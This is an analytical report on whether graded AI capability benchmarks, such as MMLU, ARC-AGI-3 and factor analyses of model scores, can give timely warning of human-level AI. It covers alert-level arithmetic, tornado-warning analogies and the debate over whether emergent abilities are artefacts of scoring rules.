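# Graded capability tests as advance warning of human-level AI

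## What advance warning would require

A graded capability test scores an artificial intelligence (AI) system by degree, such as 43 out of 100, rather than pass or fail. Researchers and policy analysts hope that such scores can warn of human-level AI, meaning a system that can do the full range of mental work an ordinary capable adult can do, before it exists. Much of the literature prefers the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but authors define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as a system with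 all the cognitive capabilities people have. A machine could meet RAND's definition but not DeepMind's, so a warning that AGI is near is only as precise as the definition it uses.

### Benchmarks, baselines and verdicts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A typical example is MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects published in 2020. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on it, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Human experts score roughly 90 percent. Sarma and colleagues recount that many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, within a few points of each other. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that systems score too high on it for the results to distinguish between them.

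Other graded scores depend on more than right answers. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has a system play small turn-based games without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the ratio of a person's moves to the system's moves, squared and capped at 1. If the person took 10 moves and the system took 100, the system scores 1 percent.

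A human baseline is the results of a described group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. For ARC-AGI-3, it is the second-best of ten first-time players. Burnell and colleagues prefer a demographically representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September 2026. If its shortfall was even across levels, it needed about 26 percent more moves than the baseline player. An average newcomer might do no better, so the same play could count as human level on a different baseline.

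The older standards for machine intelligence are mostly pass-or-fail. In the Turing test, which Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* calls the primary benchmark since 1950, a machine passes if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson held in 2005 that human-level AI would mean machines able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes a more modest test, based on a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Each of these tests would give the same failing result ten years before the first success as it would one week before. An October 2025 agreement between Microsoft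 and OpenAI also depends on a pass-or-fail judgment, since an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The panel may settle a dispute between the two companies, but it does not provide advance warning.

A pass-fail test can be easy to turn into a graded one. If the coffee robot is tested in twenty houses, a rise from 3 successes to 8 shows progress that a single trial would not. Adams and colleagues instead arranged tasks such as preschool lessons, reading comprehension and high school classes in the order of a child's mental development, as milestones toward Nilsson's standard. They thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of general intelligence was practically impossible because human intelligence is so varied.

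### Three conditions

A graded score gives useful warning if it changes before the event, people know roughly what score corresponds to the event, and the lead time is longer than people need to test, decide and prepare. Lead time is the time between the warning score and the event.

A score can rise early only if part of the ability being tested appears in systems that lack the rest. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) relies on this when it advises developers to test weaker models before a large training run and use the results to forecast what the bigger model will do. According to a 2011 argument, general intelligence does not work this way, and a partly general system might score close to zero until its last components are working.

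In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) look for early warning signs in the research itself. They ask experts to list the milestones on the way to some event and map how these depend on one another. The "canaries" are the milestones that many others depend on. One candidate is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve and revise. The event on their map is "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than human-level AI. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that once a system has a canary ability, progress on the later milestones may be very rapid. The most informative milestones may therefore also leave the least time to respond.

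Matching a test score to the arrival of human-level AI is hard because a test nearly always stands in for something else. People once used chess as a stand-in for thinking and the bar exam as a stand-in for practising law. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* points out that both turned out to be unexpectedly easier for AI than the abilities they stood for. More recently, *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* placed leading models past "domain experts" on technical and scientific benchmarks in 2025. A reader objected that domain experts are still employable. The analysis and the objection can both be right, since nobody had established what benchmark score corresponds to doing an expert's job.

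Some tests can provide evidence against human-level AI but not for it. OpenAI's o3 model scored no more than 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in the ARC series. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* described this as clear evidence against human-level intelligence, but added that a human-level score would not have been evidence for it. A low score on such a test can rule out human-level AI for the time being, but no score would show that it is close.

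Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework was an attempt at a graded scale, with six levels from "No AI" to "Superhuman" pegged to human percentiles. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* noted in 2024 that the framework left open which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, and how to measure people for comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that the framework has requirements for future benchmarks but no test that anyone can run.

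The lead-time condition is arithmetic. Take an imaginary test scored from 0 to 100, and suppose the event lies at about 80. The best system gains 4 points a month. Checking a surprising result takes 2 months, deciding what to do takes 3, and preparing takes 6, so people need 11 months. They also need an alert level, a score fixed in advance at which someone has said they will act. It has to satisfy

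alert level < event score − (points gained per month × months needed)

which here is 80 − (4 × 11) = 36. An alert at 50 would leave seven and a half months, three and a half too few. If the event really lies at 70, the limit drops to 26. And if progress doubles to 8 points a month, the limit is 80 − 88, which is below zero, and no score on the test comes early enough.

Test scores can rise quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in early September, more than ten points a month, though part of a rise like this can come from changes in how people run the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one such change, which let the model retain its earlier reasoning.

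The 11 months may also be optimistic. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that regulators could set a minimum duration for testing before release. If people run a test only once a year, AI systems can pass the alert level almost twelve months before anyone notices. The time needed to decide is the hardest to estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that no signal will serve as a fire alarm that makes it socially acceptable to act.

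### Missed warnings and false alarms

A missed warning occurs when the event happens and no reading gave notice in time. A false alarm is a reading that crosses the alert level when the event does not follow within a stated period. Without a stated period, a person could defend any alarm by saying the event is still coming.

In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) sort American tornadoes by whether a warning came before the tornado began, while it was under way, or never. Until October 2007, the weather service officially counted a warning issued during a tornado as a hit. Under that rule, a system that issued a warning just after each tornado formed would have had a perfect record while giving no advance notice.

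Lead-time figures for tornado warnings can mislead in a similar way. The share of tornadoes with an advance warning rose from 26 percent in 1986 to 70 percent in 2011. Those warnings came about 19 minutes ahead on average, with no clear trend, so people who got one had no more time than before. The official mean lead time still rose in the years before the 2007 change, because the service counted every tornado without an advance warning as zero minutes, and the zeros became fewer.

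Brooks and Correia also separate the quality of a warning system from the threshold at which forecasters issue a warning. At a given quality, a lower threshold catches more tornadoes but produces more false alarms. From 2012 the service issued shorter warnings and apparently put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The false alarm ratio, lead time and detection rate all fell, and by 2016 only half of tornadoes had a warning in advance. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the service had met its false-alarm goal in 9 of 12 years but had consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time. On the imaginary AI test, lowering the alert level from 36 to 20 gives four more months of warning but also produces more false alarms.

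Tornado forecasters can count their errors and adjust because they see hundreds of tornadoes a year. AI researchers have no hit rate to compute for human-level AI because, as Sarma and colleagues observe of AGI forecasts, it is a one-time event that has not happened. Whoever sets the alert level has to weigh the likely harms of responding too late against those of responding too early. If the response is late, dangerous abilities could be in use without safeguards. The harms of a premature response include compliance burdens that favour large incumbents and the loss of research that would otherwise have been done. Sarma and colleagues warn that these harms are diffuse and easy to underweight, since nobody can count innovations that were never pursued.

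### Three events that a warning may concern

Warning of advanced AI could mean warning of human-level AI, of the first dangerous ability, or of AI that does AI research, and these need different tests.

By the definition used here, an AI system is human-level only once it can do every ordinary kind of mental work. A test for human-level AI therefore has to be broad, and the lowest scores matter most because high scores elsewhere can't make up for them.

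For dangerous abilities, a system's highest scores matter more than its average. Shevlane and colleagues list nine such abilities, including finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, and helping someone acquire weapons. A system could have one of these and be poor at many other things. It may not even need the whole ability to be dangerous, since a human user can sometimes supply what is missing. Testers therefore need a narrow, deep test for each ability, because an average over many abilities would hide a high score on one.

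AI development is on the same list of nine, but it deserves separate tracking because it could speed up progress on everything else, raising the points gained per month in the lead-time calculation. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, and treat a figure above 50 percent as grounds for revising any forecast that assumes a long wait. This measure is limited because AI companies hold the best data, such as internal productivity figures, and because more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present rate.

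The three could arrive in any order. A system might help with a weapon years before it could do an ordinary office job. If AI takes over much of AI research first, the other two could follow sooner than their own trends suggest. An alert level set for human-level AI could therefore come too late to warn of the other two.

This worry is more than theoretical because AI abilities, as of December 2026, have advanced so unevenly. AI outperforms experts in some work and has proved longstanding open conjectures in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved one of these, the cycle double cover conjecture, but did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 games, all of which people had solved without prior knowledge or instructions. In July OpenAI reported being puzzled by this. The model's best score was 7.8 percent, a record until Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent that month. Someone who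 judged AI by these games alone would not have expected its results in mathematics.

Examples of AI falling below ordinary people do not last long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. It needed a special test setup that human newcomers do not, but the benchmark is now weak evidence that AI trails them. Gaps can persist on less familiar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers Opus 5's results in July on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below its own predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. "Approaching human level" is therefore a loose description of any current system. Sarma and colleagues write that a system that exceeds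 people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20 percent.

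## Whether a partly general system would show partial scores

A test can give early warning only if a system partway to human-level AI earns part of the score. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, argued that such a system may not. They were building OpenCog, a general AI system that combines several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. Their standard for human-level AI was roughly a machine that could pass the Turing test or get through university as a student does. They thought it was fairly easy to propose tests of whether a system had met this standard, but they were puzzled about how anyone would know that a system was 25 or 50 percent of the way there.

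Candidate tests already existed, such as making coffee in a stranger's house, answering questions about a story, or learning an arbitrary video game. For each test, some researchers felt sure that only a system well advanced toward human-level AI could pass, while others expected that a special-purpose program could too. Goertzel and Wigmore saw no way to settle such disputes except for many people to spend a long time trying hard to pass the tests.

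### The ten-component argument

Goertzel and Wigmore start from "cognitive synergy", the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on many parts working together. Suppose it takes ten parts. A system with all ten is human-level, a system with eight is badly impaired, and a system with six or seven can hardly do anything. The ten parts are hypothetical, and another design might need seven, or might have continuously varying quantities instead of separate parts. The argument depends on ability staying very low while most of the parts are added, then rising steeply with the last few.

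They then add a stronger premise: for any given task, someone can build a program that is much simpler than any six of the ten parts and does the task better than those six would. They argue that a part which has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build because it needs flexibility that a stand-alone program doesn't. This matched their experience with OpenCog, where getting a process to work with the others usually took more effort than preparing a similar process for use alone.

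Suppose a special-purpose coffee robot scores 60 out of 100 on a coffee-making test, while the general system scores 3 with six parts, 20 with eight and 95 with ten. Anyone judging by these scores would favor the coffee robot until the general system was nearly finished.

Synergy alone would keep scores low until late, so the likely error is a missed warning. A rise from 3 to 20 would still be informative if only a general system could produce it. Under the shortcut premise, however, a program with no generality could score 20 or 60, so the likely error is a false alarm. Goertzel and Wigmore's conclusion that any intermediate test favours the wrong system depends on the shortcut premise, which they acknowledge is "a good bit stronger than mere cognitive synergy".

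They offer this as conjecture and say they have proved nothing. It is convenient for people building a general system, because it implies that a lack of impressive interim results need not count against them. They anticipate the suspicion that the conjecture is self-serving and say they would celebrate a working measure of partial progress.

They also compared an unfinished system to two-thirds of a human brain, which may not be able to do much. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, gave a more mixed picture in the comments. He said that planning draws on many processes, and that a test can reliably show that a patient plans badly without showing which process failed. But he also said that an injured patient can lose one ability and keep others. If so, people with damaged brains often do get partial scores.

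### Replies from 2011

In a mailing-list message that Goertzel copied into the comments, Russell Wallace answered that a single test is of little use because a general system must do many things. He proposed a compound test of many different tasks. Goertzel replied that the winner would depend on how the tester weighted the tasks, a problem with any average across abilities. He also thought that a collection of specialised programs, one for each task, would beat a general system until it was rather advanced.

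Richard Loosemore wanted to look at how a system acquired its skills. If someone claimed to have a machine that passed the coffee test, he would be interested only if that machine had learned its way up to making coffee. Goertzel objected that a developer could program in the finished skill and have the machine reveal it gradually. Loosemore called his idea a gut feeling that he could do little to make rigorous.

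Goertzel conceded that one kind of test had promise. The tester would assemble a wide variety of tasks, announce none of them in advance, and watch the systems learn. He predicted that most general systems would do very poorly on it until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump, then improve steadily. He doubted tests that measure only what a system accomplishes, but he allowed that developers can measure progress within their own approach if they trust its theory.

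ARC-AGI-3 is close to the test that Goertzel described, and the rise in scores from near zero to perfect during 2026 looks much like what he predicted. But the early low scorers don't look like his unfinished machines, since they included GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture. A system could score low on unfamiliar tasks and still have great ability elsewhere, which other tests could detect.

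### What language models' scores have in common

Goertzel also distrusted tests because skill at verbal analogies goes with many other useful abilities in people, while the programs of 2011 that solved analogy problems reasonably well could do nothing else useful. Researchers can now check which scores go together in language models, since one system takes all the tests.

The usual tool is factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores. The researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and looks at whether models that do well in one column also do well in the others. The basic equation for a single model is

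x = Lf + e

where x is its list of test scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L holds the "loadings", which state how strongly each ability affects each test, and e is error. If one hidden ability affects every test, it is a general factor. In people, scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance, meaning the differences in scores between people.

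A general factor is largely a restatement of the average correlation. In the simplest case, where every pair among p tests correlates at the same value r, the largest component in the table accounts for this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

With twelve tests, the share would be one twelfth, or about 8 percent, if the systems were single-purpose programs whose scores were uncorrelated (r = 0). At r = 0.79, it is 81 percent.

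Language models are much nearer the high figure. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on a public suite of tasks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a far larger public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 that includes simulated professional work. Zhu counts each configuration separately, so one model can appear at several effort settings.

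| Analysis | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors: 33, 31 and 17 percent |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor: 66 percent |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Not given | First component: nearly 80 percent |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 0.79 | First component: 79 percent |

The percentages come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable. Zhu also reports that the first of three factors accounts for 74.5 percent of the variance that the tests share.

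The exception is the 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Its statistical fit was poor, which they attributed to the small sample. Still, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, so one kind of training may help one ability and hurt another. The number of factors also depends on the tests and on the rule for deciding how many to keep. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon and colleagues, 2025) used 60 models and 44 benchmarks and, according to Zhu, found eight factors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a borderline second one, which looked like strength in agentic tasks (which require a series of actions) combined with weakness in vision.

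Even if the right number is 0.56, that is above the usual figure for people, so these systems do not behave like collections of unrelated programs. Middling scores are also common. The average model in Ilić and Gignac's sample answered 49 percent of questions correctly across the twelve tests, although many of the questions had four options, so guessing would get about 25 percent of those right.

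Partial scores also help predict results on other tests and from later models. Ruan and colleagues used results on simple benchmarks from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would act as an agent. Zhu hid each of four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. A plain average of those tests explained 77 percent of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81 percent, though this advantage disappeared under some prediction methods.

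The shortcut premise therefore fails as a claim about all tests. Goertzel and Wigmore could still answer that language models are a different kind of thing from an unfinished general system, and that their own sort of system would stay near the minimum score. That may be right, but the argument would then apply only to designs that nobody has completed.

### Why a general factor does not show that the parts are present

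A strong general factor does not show that little is missing, because factor analysis works on differences between models. Suppose every model has the same six of ten necessary parts, in better or worse versions, and lacks the other four. Scores would rise and fall together, and the general factor would be very strong. Every model would score zero on any test that needed the missing parts, so the test would show no differences and add nothing to the analysis. Krakauer (2026) makes the related point in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities and not simply how many abilities there are.

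The choice of tests can hide a gap too. None of the twelve tests Ilić and Gignac used measured spatial ability, a standard part of human intelligence batteries. They thought the omission might have inflated their general factor, and declined to call that factor artificial general intelligence. They also left open whether the models showed intelligence or "achievement", by which they meant something closer to acquired expertise.

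Test scores can correlate without measuring a single ability. If a researcher gave reading, arithmetic and running tests to children aged five to fifteen, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. Model size may have a similar effect on AI test scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in such studies is often a stand-in for size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. According to Zhu, when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation in his data fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

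Developers now seldom publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date cut the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no drop at all. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* also notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Newer models are better, but a strong general factor may reflect many separate abilities improving on the same schedule, and it is little evidence of whether those abilities depend on one another.

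Kearns adds that a collection of models is a strange population to generalise from. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the whole population changes within a few years, so a factor found in the models of 2023 may not hold for those of 2026.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, show how a general factor and a large gap can coexist. They found a general factor across ten benchmarks in 156 models. They then gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests adapted from clinical ones. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that cannot contain one. The score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of tokens found with the avoidance of pointless moves. Eleven people averaged 0.90 when relying on memory and 0.98 when given a record of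 their earlier moves.

The models always had that record, yet several still scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the picture, although the text added no information about the state of the game. On text alone, the top models matched or beat people on all three tests. A tester who used only text would have missed the gap, however many models the analysis included. The human baseline came from only eleven people and these models are no longer the newest, so the result is better evidence about the method than about AI in December 2026.

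### Choosing milestones instead of scores

Researchers can also look for missing parts by listing them, as Cremer and Whittlestone attempt with their canaries. This avoids some of the trouble with shortcuts because it tracks which abilities researchers have achieved, regardless of a system's total test score. But it requires a theory of what the parts are and how they connect.

The event on their map is high-level machine intelligence, which they define as a system that performs like an average human adult on the key cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. This is close to this report's definition of human-level AI. They also cite an expert survey by Grace and colleagues that uses a stricter standard, under which AI must outperform human workers at every task.

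The list of parts came from interviews with 25 experts, which Cremer and Whittlestone describe in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop version of the work. Fourteen of the experts worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest came from fields such as psychology, animal cognition, philosophy and neuroscience. The interviewers asked about limits, such as what deep learning, the method behind current AI, would never be able to do. They did not ask for a route to human-level AI, because nobody has training in that question. Each limit became a milestone, giving a list of more than thirty abilities, from grammar and common sense to causal reasoning. Some of these overlap because the experts kept their own terms.

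The next step is to draw a causal map of the milestones. An arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely but not certain. The canaries include the milestones with the most outgoing arrows and also bottlenecks, which are single milestones that must be reached before an important later one. The method calls for a varied group of experts to draw the map together, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew this one themselves and describe it as one of many possible maps.

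The 2020 version singled out two milestones and the 2021 version added a third:

- **Symbol-like representations** break what a system observes into abstract pieces that it can label and recombine. On the map they lead to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory** leads to continual learning, learning from changing data, revising old interpretations, analogical reasoning, and coping with environments where rewards come long after the actions that earn them.
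- **Positing unobservables** means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another agent's intentions. It leads toward causal reasoning.

Cremer and Whittlestone set no pass mark for any of these and left benchmark design to later work. Whether AI has reached them is therefore a matter of judgment, based mostly on indirect evidence.

There is a good case that language models have symbol-like representations, at least in function. They write grammatical prose and have proved open conjectures, two of the abilities that this milestone was supposed to make possible. But they may do these things without the tidy internal symbols that the experts had in mind, in which case the map was wrong to show these abilities as depending on the milestone.

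AI has also made a lot of progress toward positing unobservables. In another test that Haznitrama and colleagues used, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without notice. The rule never appears in the record of past moves, so the player must infer it from feedback. Several models scored in the human range. The perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is similar evidence, since its games also come without stated rules. Both results provide little evidence about inferring intentions, which the milestone includes.

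Flexible memory is the milestone that AI had not clearly reached. On the map, this means memory that a system updates as it learns and carries into new tasks. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Haznitrama and colleagues had to give the models the full history of moves at every turn. A long record, or the setting that let OpenAI's model retain its earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, can make up for much of this, but it is still closer to rereading notes than to the memory on the map.

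Models have nonetheless gained some of the abilities that flexible memory was supposed to unlock. Haznitrama and colleagues' third test presents a grid of patterns with one cell missing, a standard measure of abstract reasoning that requires much the same skill as analogy. The best models matched or beat people on the text version. This does not refute the map, because an arrow means only that one ability makes another more likely, but it does weaken flexible memory as a canary. Someone who waited for flexible memory before raising an alarm would have had no warning of AI's results in mathematics.

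## How the scoring rule can create or hide a sudden jump

Goertzel and Wigmore expected a partly general system to score close to zero until its last parts were working. Language models' scores have followed much the same curve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered dozens of examples of what they called emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller models lack. The score stays near the level of guessing as models grow, then rises sharply past a certain size. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models.

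One of their examples is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. The test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as their training computation grew by several orders of magnitude. The score then jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model, jumped similarly at 68 billion parameters and about five times as much training computation.

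A flat stretch can also mislead people about why models fail at a task and how far off the ability is. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the suggested changes, using roughly eight times as much training computation.

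If abilities really arrive this way, a graded test can't warn of them. But Wei and colleagues also noticed that a scoring rule with no partial credit could make steady improvement look like a jump. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned increasing probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. Wei and colleagues considered this an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

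### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a quantitative argument. Suppose an answer has L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If the answer counts only when every step is right, then

score ≈ p^L

A step here can be a single token, the short piece of text that a language model produces at one time, such as a digit. For an answer of ten steps, the formula gives these results:

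| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The increase from 50 to 80 percent per step is the largest in the table, but it adds only 11 points to the all-or-nothing score, while the increase from 80 to 95 percent adds 49. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that performance barely improved for a long time and then suddenly jumped.

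To link this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and equals −log p when there is one right token. With constants c and α, where α is negative, they write the loss as (N/c)^α, which gives

score ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

The formula is smooth, but its curve looks abrupt because L multiplies the loss inside an exponential, and a longer answer makes the rise look sharper. The independence assumption is false, as they acknowledge, because one mistake often leads to another. Clustered mistakes would make the all-or-nothing score higher than p^L for the same average p.

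They tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and scored the same answers in two ways. Performance jumped on answers of four or five digits when they required an exact match, but improved steadily when they counted how many changes would turn the model's answer into the right one. The jump on these tasks therefore came from the scoring rule.

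"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined which scoring rules go with reported jumps across BIG-Bench. Only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred rules had any hand-labelled emergent abilities, and two of those four accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules. In a more direct test, the jumps disappeared when the paper rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the true value (1 if the option is correct, 0 if not).

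Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps where nobody had reported any. Small image-recognition networks got steadily better at reading handwritten digits as the networks grew. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly, the same networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, but not that every reported jump has this cause. The researchers say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

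### Why a small test reads zero

A low all-or-nothing score can still give warning if people can measure it. If a model scores 1 percent on a ten-step task, its per-step success rate p is about 0.63, so it already gets most steps right. But many tests are too small to distinguish 1 percent from zero.

Suppose a model passes one attempt in 10,000 and the test has 100 questions. The model will score zero about 99 percent of the time. If its pass rate rises tenfold, it will still score zero about 90 percent of the time, and if the rate rises a hundredfold, about 37 percent. A zero on 100 questions rules out only pass rates above about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tried, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy rose smoothly with size.

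Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, increased the number of attempts at each question instead of the number of questions. In their method, PassUntil, a model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness, and a program checks each answer. The process stops after a set number of successes, r, usually one or two. If that takes K attempts, the score is r/K. When r is 1, a model that first succeeds on its 8,000th attempt scores 1/8,000, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly have given it zero. They stopped at 100,000 attempts to limit computation.

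Hu and colleagues then used these tiny scores for prediction. If the score follows exp(−cN^−α), which is the formula above with its constants rearranged, a graph of log(−log(score)) against log(N) is a straight line. They fitted the curve to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and extended it to predict the score of a model with 2.4 billion. They trained two series of models on different data and tested them on programming problems (HumanEval), questions about dates, and naming films from emoji.

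| Test | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05 percent error reported in the abstract is the best of four. These four predictions come from fitting a separate curve to each question, using the model's loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest ones. A simpler fit to each test as a whole had errors of between 9 and 21 percent. The largest error in the table is on Emoji Movie, the only one of the three tests that researchers had commonly cited as emergent. Even so, a prediction with a 19 percent error is much better than a conventional test, which would have shown nothing at all.

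The prediction covered only a small increase in scale, since the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much computing as the next largest. OpenAI had made a longer-range prediction for GPT-4. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), OpenAI forecast the model's average log pass rate on HumanEval from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computing. Individual problems did not always follow the trend.

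PassUntil needs a task on which guessing almost never succeeds. On a four-option question, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides any small real ability. It also needs an automatic checker, because 100,000 answers are too many to mark by hand.

A more serious limit came from eight tasks in which models had to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, the score grew faster than the formula allows. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues could fit curves to the five after the fact but did not predict them. They also proved that a chain of steps, each improving at its own rate, gives slower growth than the formula, so multi-step answers can't explain the acceleration. They suggest instead that a model has several internal mechanisms for the same task and a faster-improving one eventually takes over,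 though they describe their test of this as superficial. If they are right, a trend from small models could look regular and still badly underestimate a larger model's score.

### Jumps that survive a change of scoring rule

Other researchers found abrupt changes even with smooth scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared their test results with their training loss instead of their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models stayed at the level of guessing until loss reached about 2.2, then improved gradually. The four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (math word problems).

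Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks by the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, which is a continuous measure, and the bend at 2.2 remained. They also objected to the Brier score as evidence against emergence. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100 percent has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, but a move from the first to the second would look like steady progress. Smooth scores can therefore give a false early sign, although strict scores can also hide a real one.

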